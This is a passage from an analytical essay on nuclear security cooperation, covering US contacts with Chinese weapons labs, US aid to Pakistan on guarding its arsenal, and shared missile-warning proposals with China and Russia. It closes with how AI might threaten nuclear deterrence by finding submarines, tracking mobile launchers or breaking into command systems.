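Washington had some reason to be careful about sharing advice on warhead safety. The Chinese told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before a test ban. During his week in Mianyang, and without his knowledge, China carried out a test that later helped it build missiles with several warheads. In July 1996 it tested a device with safer explosives. China was using the same series of tests to make its warheads lighter, smaller and safer, so American advice on safe design could easily have helped it make them lighter and smaller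 too. A lock raises less of this concern because it does not make a warhead smaller.

### How the Cox Report ended the exchange

In 1998 a House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. It soon extended the investigation to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead for Trident submarine missiles. On 25 May 1999 the committee reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

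A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also wanted a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, which it thought might be valuable for safety and command and control. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox Report and considered some of its conclusions unwarranted. The report had suggested that the laboratory contacts were uncontrolled. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper from the Livermore laboratory, replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the start.

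The formal programme is also an unlikely source of the leak, because its workshops began in 1996, a year after the informant appeared. But weapons scientists from the two countries had been visiting each other for years by then, and nobody has publicly established where the information came from.

American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government then broke off relations with the laboratories. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who headed the agency that oversaw the laboratories, wrote to General Qian Shaojun, the head of China's nuclear weapons research, offering to resume contact. Qian wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept that it had been legal, but not beneficial.

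Qian's insistence was partly personal. The Chinese public largely believed the American accusations, and the pioneers of the weapons programme found that even their relatives thought they had relied on theft. Hecker, who gives this account, had promoted the exchange and wanted it resumed, but he heard this directly from the Chinese scientists involved.

American laboratories kept working with China's civilian nuclear institutes, including on radioactive materials near the venues of the 2008 Olympics. Hecker believes this work improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he concedes that the Americans could not tell how much of it the military sites had adopted, because they had lost contact with the people who ran those sites.

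### The package for Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998, about two weeks after India did. The United States responded with sanctions, then lifted them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Congressional Research Service, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, 2016). American officials had debated sharing security techniques right after the tests. They took up the question again in 2001, the year Pakistani nuclear scientists met al-Qaeda leaders, according to press reports. Secretary of State Colin Powell offered help during a visit to Islamabad that October.

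The help that followed cost almost $100 million over six years and was funded from secret parts of the federal budget, according to Sanger and Broad's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007). Their newspaper had learned of the programme in 2004 but held the story for three years at the White House's request, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NY Times Says It Held Back Story on Pakistan-US Nuclear Security Program*.

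According to Joshi, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the money bought Pakistan night-vision goggles, helicopters, and equipment for surveillance and for detecting nuclear material. The United States also trained Pakistani staff and began to build a training centre, which was still unfinished in November 2007. American officials gave briefings on export controls and on personnel reliability, the vetting of people who work with nuclear weapons. These measures would help guards keep outsiders away from a weapon or catch a disloyal colleague, but they would not stop someone who already had a weapon from setting it off.

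Many nuclear experts in the American government wanted to go further and offer Pakistan PALs, because they considered its arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. State Department officials and others replied that the transfer would be illegal under the NPT and American law, and this view prevailed. Joshi thinks Pakistan has probably fitted its own locks.

The Pakistani government had its own reasons to limit the cooperation. When the story appeared, its Foreign Office complained of a "distorted picture" and said that its "red lines" had always been clear, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). It described the programme as learning from other countries' best practices. Pakistan would not show the Americans how it used their equipment, because a list of the sites with American cameras would come close to revealing where it kept its warheads. In April 2008,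 reports that Washington wanted to post an official at its embassy to coordinate nuclear matters caused an uproar in Pakistan.

### What Article I of the NPT forbids

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it counts as a nuclear-weapon state even though it did not join the treaty until 1992. Pakistan first tested in 1998 and has never joined. As a party to the treaty, the United States must treat Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

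Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the treaty's nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", whether ally or rival. The United States could sell Britain Trident missiles, for example, but could not give it the warheads.

In the same article, the nuclear-weapon states also promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to "manufacture" such weapons, or to gain them or "control" over them by some other route. Because this promise covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, it did not prevent the United States from helping France or Russia, and China could lawfully receive the same help.

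The Energy Department's answer to Agnew therefore looks wrong. A lock is not a nuclear weapon, and supplying one would not have given China control of any weapon it did not already control. Officials had a better argument under American law, which restricts sharing weapon designs with any country.

Pakistan is a harder case because the ban on assistance does apply to it. On a narrow reading, a lock does not help a country manufacture or acquire a weapon it already has, and only makes that weapon harder for the wrong person to use. But Pakistan was still building weapons, and a modern lock sits deep inside the warhead, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that supplying locks for future warheads assists in their manufacture. Joshi asks more broadly whether the help would add to a country's nuclear capability, and notes that better security might increase Pakistan's confidence in its deterrent.

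The word "control" also creates a problem. Governments install coded locks to gain firmer control over their weapons. A strict reader could therefore say that the supplier has helped a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire control, although the government would reply that it already had it.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) examines a different dispute, over whether nuclear sharing, in which the United States and Russia station weapons on allies' territory, is legal. Hood considers the ordinary meaning of Article I and of Article II, which sets out the matching duties of non-nuclear-weapon states, along with the negotiating records and later practice. She finds that "transfer" can mean moving a weapon or giving up possession of it, and "control" can mean full power over a weapon or only some influence over it. She concludes that the treaty clearly prohibits handing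 weapons to allies in wartime, but that nobody can determine from these articles whether it permits stationing weapons abroad, training allied crews or planning their use together.

Her findings apply only partly to safety devices, because the argument about Pakistan depends mainly on the meaning of "assist" and "manufacture", words that matter less in her dispute. But her findings do make it harder to believe that the treaty's text forced the decision. The United States has long held that the NPT allows it to train allied pilots to use American nuclear bombs. If it could read the treaty so generously for NATO, it could have found a lawful way to advise Pakistan on locks, had it wanted to.

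### American secrets and Pakistani suspicions

The Atomic Energy Act was a more definite obstacle than the treaty. According to Joshi, the act requires a nuclear cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement after the relevant section, before the United States can transfer even the non-nuclear parts of a weapon. Pakistan asked for such an agreement, and American officials refused. Joshi points out that the United States had no 123 agreement with Russia when it began helping to secure warheads there. But that help began with blankets, railcars and containers, which are not parts of a weapon, so it is a weak precedent for supplying locks.

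In a law for 2003, Congress made it American policy to work with India and Pakistan on modern systems to protect "nuclear devices and materiel" from theft and unauthorised use, as long as this was consistent with the NPT. The government could also have declassified the basic principles of PALs, as one of Lewis's friends proposed after Pakistan's military coup in 1999. Publication would not have required an agreement with any particular country, much as the speeches and articles of the 1960s had not.

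The fear of revealing American designs is reasonable for a modern lock but less so for the basic idea. To fit an American lock inside a Pakistani warhead, engineers from both countries would need to discuss its circuits. Pakistan might learn how the United States protects its own weapons, and therefore how to bypass that protection. Joshi adds that Washington may have feared Pakistan would pass this knowledge to China. But the principle of a coded lock had been public since the early 1960s, and American engineers could have explained an obsolete version without exposing the current ones.

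Pakistan suspected that an American lock might contain a "kill switch", a hidden means by which Washington could turn off its weapons. The suspicion is plausible because some American PALs already disable the weapon when they detect tampering, and the buyer has to trust that nothing else will trigger that mechanism. The press also reported from time to time that the United States was planning for the forcible seizure of Pakistan's weapons.

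A kill switch would be a common failure that could disable every weapon at once, like the shared design flaw that could remove both submarines in the earlier example. Suppose Pakistan puts the chance that its locks contain a working switch at q. If Washington would use the switch, the chance that at least one weapon remains usable is at most 1 − q, however many weapons Pakistan builds and however well it hides them. If q is 10%, that chance is at most 90%.

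Pakistani engineers could reduce q by taking the lock apart, but the United States would not want them to, because they would learn its secrets. Russia and the United States avoided this problem with the container monitor because Russia built the device and the Americans only paid, advised and tested. Pakistan could have built its own locks with the same sort of advice. Fear of a kill switch is therefore a good explanation for Pakistan's reluctance to accept hardware, but it doesn't explain why Washington withheld advice.

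### Rewards for proliferation, and weapons kept ready

Some analysts opposed any help because they thought it would signal acceptance of India's and Pakistan's weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*. Congress shared this concern, and the negotiators of the 2003 law noted that talks on the subject would not mean recognising either country as a nuclear-weapon state. Agnew replied that any country that acquires nuclear weapons should get help with locks, because unauthorised use would be a disaster whoever owned the weapon.

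A government is unlikely to endure years of expense and sanctions to obtain a lock, so the help itself is a poor reward, but recognition is a stronger one. Pakistan wanted to be accepted as a nuclear power, and other countries considering a bomb would have noticed if that had happened within a few years of its tests. The secrecy of the $100 million programme reduced this problem, and a quiet briefing on locks would have done the same.

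Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, raised a more serious objection. A new nuclear state may start with its weapons in pieces at separate sites, and locks could give it the confidence to assemble them. This resembles the worry that locks let Moscow keep more missiles on alert. The Congressional Research Service also warned that technical safety measures could make Indian and Pakistani weapons easier to deploy.

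Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have one chance in 1,000 each year of breaking into any given site. If they need parts from two sites, and the break-ins are independent, their chance of getting a working weapon is one in a million. If the state stores complete weapons without locks, the chance is one in 1,000. A lock that stops 99 thieves out of 100 reduces it to one in 100,000, which is still ten times the risk of keeping the parts separate. Feaver's objection therefore holds if the state assembles its weapons because it has the locks.

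But the state may assemble them anyway. Let a be the chance that it does so without locks, and assume the worst about locks, that they make assembly certain. The locks still reduce the risk of theft if

a/1,000 + (1 − a)/1,000,000 > 1/100,000,

which is true whenever a is greater than about 0.9%. On these figures, a supplier should withhold the locks only if it is almost sure that the state will otherwise keep its weapons in pieces.

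Nobody could have been as sure about Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2005 that Pakistan had strong incentives to place nuclear forces near the front, because its army was weaker than India's and it was prepared to use nuclear weapons first. In 2011 Pakistan tested a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 60 kilometres. The lack of American locks did not keep Pakistan from developing battlefield weapons, though its own locks may have made it more confident about doing so. As in the Soviet case, the calculation leaves out the danger of a hasty launch.

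Protection from thieves can also conflict with protection from an enemy. Weapons are easier to guard at a few sites, but a few sites are also easier for an enemy to destroy. If India had an 80% chance of destroying each Pakistani site, it would have a 51% chance of destroying all of them if there were three (0.8^3), but only an 11% chance if there were ten. Yet ten sites would give thieves more than three times as many places to try. The Congressional Research Service noted that Russia did not have to worry about a preemptive strike when it moved its warheads to fewer sites, whereas Pakistan expected one in every crisis. Following American advice on guarding weapons too closely could therefore have reduced Pakistan's second-strike capability.

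### Law, politics or lack of contact

Help for Russia began in the same decade in which Washington refused China, so the comparison shows which obstacles governments could get around.

| Obstacle | China | Pakistan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT ban on assistance | Did not apply | Applied, but its reach was unclear | Did not apply |
| American fear of revealing designs | Strong | Strong | Present, but the two sides chose subjects that avoided it |
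| Recipient's fear of a hidden switch | No public sign of it | Strong | Russia avoided it by building its own equipment |
| Political support in Washington | Weak, and gone by 1999 | Strong for guarding weapons, weak for locks | Strong in the 1990s |
| Contact between weapons specialists | Many visits, little joint work | Training and briefings, away from the warheads | Joint projects for more than a decade |

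The treaty cannot explain why China did not receive the locks. American secrecy law could have stopped a transfer of designs to China, but it applied to Russia too, and Washington and Moscow still cooperated extensively within its limits. The two cases differed in political support. Helping Russia secure its warheads was popular in Washington after the Soviet collapse, while China was a rising power suspected of spying.

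Ding puts more weight on contact, arguing that complex safety technology passes only between engineers who have worked together for years. China is an awkward case for him because the contact existed and politics reduced it. By 1994 scientists from the two weapons programmes had known each other for over a decade, and the Chinese had opened their test site to Americans. The State Department then confined the exchange to safeguards, and as a result the Los Alamos scientists lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers. Ding could answer that tours and lectures do not build the kind of trust that comes from solving a technical problem together, and that some of the visitors were gathering intelligence. That is fair, but the American government kept the two sides from starting joint work on weapon safety.

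Pakistan fits his argument better, since its engineers had hardly any contact with American weapon designers. But the law, the fear of exposing American designs and Pakistan's suspicion of a kill switch all discouraged a transfer of hardware, and any one of them might have been enough to stop it. If Congress had removed the legal barrier in 2001, Pakistan would probably still have declined American-made locks. It might have accepted advice on building its own, which Washington could have given at much less risk.

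Official American cooperation with China on nuclear security has also since stopped. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, held talks between Chinese and American experts near Beijing in July 2026 to keep some discussion going. Hecker puts China's arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads and expects its missiles to become more likely to survive an attack and more ready to fire. Good locks will matter more as that happens, and the United States has lost one of its few ways of finding out whether China has them.

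## Offers of warning data and missile defence to rivals

In November 1973, Henry Kissinger offered to send China warnings of Soviet missile launches detected by American satellites. Such warnings are more directly useful for surviving an attack than American weapon locks, which China never received. Three months earlier, Kissinger had declined to offer the same kind of link to France, an ally.

### Kissinger's offer to Zhou Enlai

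China had reason to fear a disarming strike. Its troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969, and its leaders then heard rumours that Moscow was asking its East European allies about an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities, according to ChinaFile's *Mission to Mao*. When Kissinger, the secretary of state, met Premier Zhou Enlai in Beijing on 10 November 1973, he said that Soviet leaders kept proposing to exchange information on China with Washington. He thought that they probably had the photographs they needed, and that they wanted a sign that the United States would accept the destruction of China's nuclear force.

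Kissinger had ordered studies of how the United States could help China, and only four or five American officials knew of them. *Kissinger Offered China Aid in 1971* (Schweid, 1999) quotes him as promising ideas on "how to lessen the vulnerability of your forces" and on increasing warning time. He wanted no formal relationship and asked for nothing in return. One of his aides could pass on the studies' conclusions if a Chinese marshal was interested.

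Late on 13 November he became more specific, telling Zhou that the United States could supply equipment and other services in a long war with the Soviet Union. For the present he wanted to "shorten the period of vulnerability", and he proposed a hot line that would carry satellite warnings to Beijing within minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Statements on the U.S. Tilt Toward China*. The data would go first to Washington, then to Beijing by a route that would not attract attention. The South China Morning Post's book review *Building a wall of intrigue* adds that he offered blueprints for modern radars. These radars would have given China sensors of its own, so it would not have had to rely only on what Washington chose to send over the hot line.

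With a few minutes' notice of a Soviet attack, Chinese leaders could have reached shelters and some aircraft could have taken off. Most Chinese missiles would not have been saved, because they used liquid fuel and took hours to prepare, while a Soviet missile would have arrived in well under half an hour. Earlier intelligence that Soviet forces were preparing to attack would have been more useful, because it might have given crews time to fuel or move the missiles.

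China never replied to the offer. Zhou had seemed interested, but according to the South China Morning Post, when he hurried to consult Chairman Mao Zedong after midnight, Mao's attendants would not let him in. In this account, Zhou told Kissinger in the morning that he found the offer interesting, and Mao later let it lapse. The published American record of that morning's meeting covers Japan, Congress and Pakistan but does not include Zhou's remark.

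Within two weeks, Mao had the Politburo begin attacking Zhou for "rightist capitulationism" in his dealings with the United States. The attacks lasted from 25 November to 5 December. ChinaFile attributes them to Mao's resentment of the publicity Zhou had received, while the book review connects them with Kissinger's offer, and the timing fits either explanation.

William Burr, who edited the transcripts, thinks that China did not want to get too close to the United States. His commentary, the National Security Archive's *Notes and Excerpts*, also describes a February 1973 conversation in which Mao suggested to Kissinger that Washington might condone a Soviet attack on China as a way of crippling Moscow. This suggests a more specific reason. If Mao believed this, the hot line was of little use to him, because the Americans would have been most tempted to withhold warnings in the war he feared.

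Kissinger also had a reason to cut the link one day. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had warned him of serious repercussions if the United States and China began a military relationship. In *My Visit to China*, his report to Nixon, Kissinger (1973) called the two countries "tacit allies" and wrote of balancing this relationship against public détente with Moscow. A president who later cared more about détente could have ended the warnings without breaking any treaty.

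The National Security Archive reports that from as early as the mid-1970s the United States set up listening posts in China to monitor Soviet missile tests and military communications, and that China received a share of the data. This arrangement did last, and the posts kept working even after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Because the posts were on Chinese soil and Washington badly wanted their data, China could retaliate if the Americans stopped sharing, which gave it leverage it would not have had with the hot line.

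### Reagan's promise to share missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, some of them based in space, that could shoot down missiles in flight. Reagan thought defence a much safer basis for peace than the threat of mutual destruction. He offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, but its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gorbachev worried that an effective defence would give the United States an advantage in striking first.

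A simplified example shows why a defence can help an attacker. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and a warhead that reaches a silo has a 90% chance of destroying it. A side with a working defence stops 90% of the warheads fired at it. One side fires all its missiles at the other's silos.

| Who has a working defence | Victim's missiles left | Retaliatory warheads that arrive |
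|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 100 | 100 |
| The attacker only | 100 | 10 |
| Both sides | 910 | 91 |
| Both sides, but the attacker can disable the victim's | 100 | 10 |

On these figures, a defence on one side cuts the other side's retaliation by nine-tenths, and sharing the defence restores nearly all of the loss. Reagan's offer therefore addressed the right concern, which was that an American defence would weaken Soviet retaliation. But it would have worked only if the Soviet Union received the defence at about the same time as the United States, and if the Americans kept no way of defeating the Soviet system.

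Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise for ten years not to withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. During that time they would confine any space-based parts of a defence to laboratories, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In the *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan read out the final American text, which accepted the ten years but kept the right to continue "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty". He interpreted the treaty as allowing his missile defence programme. He also proposed to eliminate ballistic missiles within those ten years, after which either side could deploy defences as insurance.

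Gorbachev replied that he doubted the Americans would keep their promise to share missile defence, since they would not even share oil-drilling technology. The comparison was fair, because Washington and its allies had for decades restricted exports of advanced equipment to the Soviet bloc, and a missile defence would have contained far more sensitive computers and sensors than a drilling rig. The summit ended without an agreement.

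Reagan may well have been sincere, but he could not bind his successors. He would leave office in January 1989, years before there was a working system to hand over, and Congress and the Pentagon would have had many chances to stop the transfer. Military engineers would also have had good grounds to object, because a country has to understand how the system tells warheads from decoys in order to maintain it, and could use that knowledge to design better decoys. Reagan was in effect asking Gorbachev to accept the American programme at once in return for help that might arrive in the 1990s.

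Later events did not make such a promise easier to trust. The United States never gave Moscow a missile defence. It withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built its own interceptors. By April 2007 it had 15 in Alaska and two in California, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Side by side in Colorado

After the Cold War, American officials worried more about a mistaken Russian attack than a deliberate one. In January 1995 Russian warning crews briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Russia was also losing warning coverage, and in 1998 it shut down a radar in newly independent Latvia. On 2 September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would exchange warning data. Although Clinton was facing impeachment and Yeltsin was ailing, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*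 considers the agreement important because each country still kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use.

The first result was a temporary centre for the Year 2000 (Y2K) problem. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and nobody could be sure how warning computers would behave when 99 became 00. Screens might go blank or show missiles that did not exist. Russia had suspended military contacts with Washington in spring 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but it agreed in September to take part.

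From late December 1999 to mid-January 2000, Russian and American officers sat side by side at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado and watched launch information from American sensors. The Russians had a direct line to Moscow. The computers caused no false alarm. The sensors detected short-range Scud missiles that Russian forces were firing at targets in Chechnya, so the Russians could see that real launches appeared on the screens.

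The centre was easy to set up because it ran for only a few weeks at an existing American base and Russia did not have to reveal data from its own sensors. Both governments also feared a computer fault that neither had caused. American officials had a strong reason to tell the Russians the truth, since Russian missiles launched by mistake would have hit the United States.

### A centre that never opened and a satellite that never flew

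The Joint Data Exchange Center was supposed to make this cooperation permanent. The two governments wanted to build on the success of the Y2K venture, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Russia's new president, agreed to set up the centre when they met in Moscow on 4 June 2000. One reason they gave in the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) was the need to limit the consequences of a false warning of missile attack.

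This time both sides would share data from their sensors, almost immediately and continuously, according to an American summary kept in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News*. The centre would also store the notices that the two countries sent each other before launching missiles or space rockets, and other countries could later join this notification scheme. Such notices address mistakes like the Norwegian one, in which Norway had announced its rocket in advance but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews.

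The Joint Data Exchange Center was to occupy a converted building on the outskirts of Moscow. Russia insisted that the United States pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar in about 2001 that the centre could open for testing by the end of 2002 if negotiators settled these points within two months, but they did not, according to an old report on the Fox News website (2015). The same questions were holding up other American work in Russia. The Arms Control Association reported in 2007 that the governments had resolved them the previous autumn, but the State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) shows that American lawyers were back in Moscow that day to discuss the centre's liability terms.

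By then Russia had a more serious objection. The United States planned to put missile interceptors in Poland, near Russia's border, and Russian officials did not want to give it sensitive technical details of their warning systems. Someone who knows where a warning system has poor coverage can plan an attack through the gap. The concern was less pressing in 2000, when the ABM Treaty was still in force.

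Taxes and liability caused the first delays, but they hardly explain why two governments that created the Y2K centre in a few months failed to open this one in eight years. Either president could have overruled his lawyers if he had thought the danger urgent. *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, a later study from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, calls the centre "potentially pathbreaking, yet currently non-operational".

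The Russian-American Observation Satellites project (RAMOS) ended similarly. It began in the early 1990s as a plan for two satellites that would watch the same missile launch or patch of cloud from different angles. The stereo view would help distinguish a rocket's flame from sunlight reflected off high clouds, which had caused a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Engineers from both countries worked on the design for about a decade. Costs rose, the American side repeatedly changed the plan, and the governments struggled to agree on terms for building the satellites. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, which wanted to spend its money on interceptors, cancelled the project in 2004.

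RAMOS would have lessened one weakness of the data centre. If each country received the satellites' signals directly at its own ground station, neither could secretly alter what the other saw. But joint ownership meant that the project needed both governments' consent at every stage, so either could end it.

Proposals to share data continued for some years. The Moscow Times (2012) suggested that Russia could send the United States data from two south-facing radars, one at Armavir in southern Russia and one it leased at Gabala in Azerbaijan. Russia gave up Gabala at the end of that year after failing to agree on the rent. It kept Armavir and continued building new radars on its own territory and a new series of warning satellites.

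### Russian help with China's warning system

Putin announced in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. He said it would greatly strengthen China's defences, and that only Russia and the United States had such systems. China had turned down or ignored an American offer of missile warning in 1973, when it feared the Soviet Union. In 2019 it was accepting Russian help, mainly against the United States.

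Neither government has disclosed much about the work. Russian newspapers reported in 2019 that Vympel, a Russian developer of warning systems, had a software contract worth about $60 million. This would pay for only a small part of a national system, and China was already building its own large radars and infrared satellites. The Pentagon reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert could reach a command centre within three or four minutes. Nobody has shown publicly how much of this performance depends on Russian help.

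If the reports are right, Russia supplied knowledge and software for a system that China owns and operates. Moscow cannot switch off the Chinese satellites in a crisis, although the Russian engineers who wrote part of the software may know its weaknesses. China can look for those weaknesses and replace the code if necessary.

Russia also took a risk in helping, because China is its neighbour and Chinese sensors can watch for Russian missiles as well as American ones. Moscow presumably thought a Chinese force that was harder to surprise would complicate American planning, and that helping would bring Russia some influence and income. It also has an interest in accurate Chinese warning, because American land-based missiles aimed at China would fly over Russian territory. The result is mixed for the United States. China can now hope to launch its missiles before an attack arrives, which makes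 a disarming strike less attractive but a false alarm more dangerous.

### Supplied data and owned sensors

A country that relies on another's warning data has to trust the supplier to be honest when an attack may be under way. The supplier can withhold a warning if it is the attacker or has decided not to interfere. It can also send a false one, perhaps to make the recipient move its forces or fire at a third country. Encryption can confirm that a warning came from the supplier, but not that it is accurate.

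Suppose that a supplier's sensors detect 95% of attacks and that it passes on 90% of the warnings when somebody else is attacking. The recipient then learns of about 86% of such attacks. It learns of none that the supplier launches or approves. If s is the share of the total danger that comes from attacks of this second kind, the feed warns of a fraction

0.86 × (1 − s)

of all attacks. A cruder system that the recipient owns might detect 70%, whoever the attacker is. It is the better choice whenever s is above about 19%. A close ally of the supplier would put s near zero and prefer the feed. A country whose main fear is the supplier itself would hardly benefit from the feed at all.

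A country with some sensors of its own could use a rival's feed as a second source of warning, but the supplier could then interfere with its decision to launch. Suppose its own system and the feed each have a 90% chance of recognising a real attack and a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given crisis, and that their errors are independent. If leaders launch only when both report an attack, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 in 10,000, but the supplier can block retaliation by withholding a warning. If leaders launch when either source reports an attack, they will recognise 99% of real attacks, but the risk of a false alarm rises to about 2% and the supplier can cause one deliberately.

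A country can most safely use a warning supplied by a rival to prompt steps it can reverse, such as moving leaders to a shelter or sending mobile launchers out of their garages, because it loses little if the warning is false. It should not decide whether to fire a missile based on the rival's data alone.

Raw data are harder to fake than a finished report, because the recipient can check them against known launches and look for inconsistencies. But they also show how well the supplier's sensors work. Russian officials gave a reason like this for refusing to share data with a country that was putting interceptors in Poland. A supplier that is afraid of the recipient will prefer to send conclusions, which the recipient can't check.

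The Y2K centre is the best evidence that warning data supplied by a former enemy can be useful. Instead of having to trust an anonymous message, the Russians could question the Americans beside them, telephone Moscow, and compare the screens with launches their own forces had just carried out. If the Americans had suddenly sent them out of the room, that would also have been a warning.

These checks were good at catching accidents but much weaker against a planned deception, because everything on the screens still came from American sensors. The United States could have hidden a missile attack by showing no launches for about half an hour, the flight time of an intercontinental missile, without telling the American officers in the room. Several weeks of honest reports beforehand would have made the deception more effective. The centre succeeded at a time when neither side expected an attack,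 and it closed long before the two governments had another serious crisis.

A state that collects its own data inside a rival's territory can also use that data to plan an attack. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's aircraft photograph their territory to show that neither was preparing for war. The Soviet government definitively rejected the proposal two weeks later, according to McDonnell. The photographs would also have shown an attacker where to aim. McDonnell advises negotiators to avoid inspections so invasive that one side could use them to gather intelligence for its own advantage. Radars that point outward from the recipient's own soil don't have this drawback.

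A state's own sensors also have limits. A ground radar detects an intercontinental missile only when it rises above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact, while a satellite can detect the launch. Many states cannot afford satellites. Radars are also large and fixed, and in May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged the one at Armavir. In such a case, a feed from abroad could be a valuable backup, provided the supplier had no part in the attack.

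The radar blueprints that Kissinger reportedly offered Zhou in 1973 would have suited China better than the hot line. China could have tested the finished radars on satellites whose orbits it already knew, and kept using the radars whatever Washington later agreed with Moscow. But Chinese engineers would have needed years to build them, and Mao might have rejected the blueprints too.

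## Which AI-enabled threats outside help could counter

AI could threaten a nuclear force in several ways, and outside help could counter some of them much better than others. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) lists what a disarming strike requires. The attacker must keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles launched by the forces that survive. It must also overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost has kept these tasks out of reach more than physical limits have, and that a large AI lead could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

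### Finding submarines

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The following decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be by the time that submarine retired.

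The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it has a possible mechanism. Superconducting sensors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance caused by a metal hull, but they work only at very low temperatures. AI has begun to help researchers search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make such sensors easier to deploy in large numbers. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026.

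Pimpale puts more weight on satellites. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lasers could find even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Because satellites would reveal a submarine only occasionally, underwater drones would have to follow it.

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment are more sceptical. They said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and that modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater. A navy can also confuse its pursuers by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker has to locate every submarine at once, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

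There are good reasons to doubt that submarines will soon be easy to find. Even if science speeds up, navies will still have to build satellites and drones, and a navy can use what it learns about detecting submarines to disguise its own. But the second reason assumes that the side hiding its submarines keeps up with the science. A restraining state might not, and outside help could matter most in that case.

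### Tracking mobile launchers

Missile launchers on trucks look easier for AI to find. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. It also has many pictures of Chinese launchers, which China parades through Beijing, and could train software to recognise them. Launcher crews have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but the radar satellites that Pimpale describes would work in both conditions.

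A simple calculation shows what better tracking would change. A launcher that drives at speed v for a time t after its last sighting could be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. If a warhead destroys any launcher within a distance r, the attacker needs about

(vt/r)^2

warheads to cover the circle. For a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, a delay of 30 minutes and an r of 3 kilometres, that is about 44 warheads for one launcher. If the delay falls to ten minutes, the number falls to five. Pimpale gives ten minutes as the flight time of a submarine missile fired on a low path from 2,000 kilometres away. These values are illustrative, and launchers that keep to roads are easier to cover.

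The formula also implies that some cheap countermeasures would help. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed, and Winter-Levy mentions faster driving as a way for a state without advanced technology to protect itself. Lalwani adds netting over roads and decoy vehicles. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites, though that would be provocative.

### Breaking into command systems

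An attacker could block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Lalwani and Winter-Levy point out that a command bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles while the digital networks that connect it to the forces are not. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, counts more than 250 separate systems in American nuclear command and control. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the systems carrying launch orders might be open to attack. They also see a weakness in the president's sole authority to order a launch, because assassinating the president could leave the country unable to respond until officials established who was in charge.

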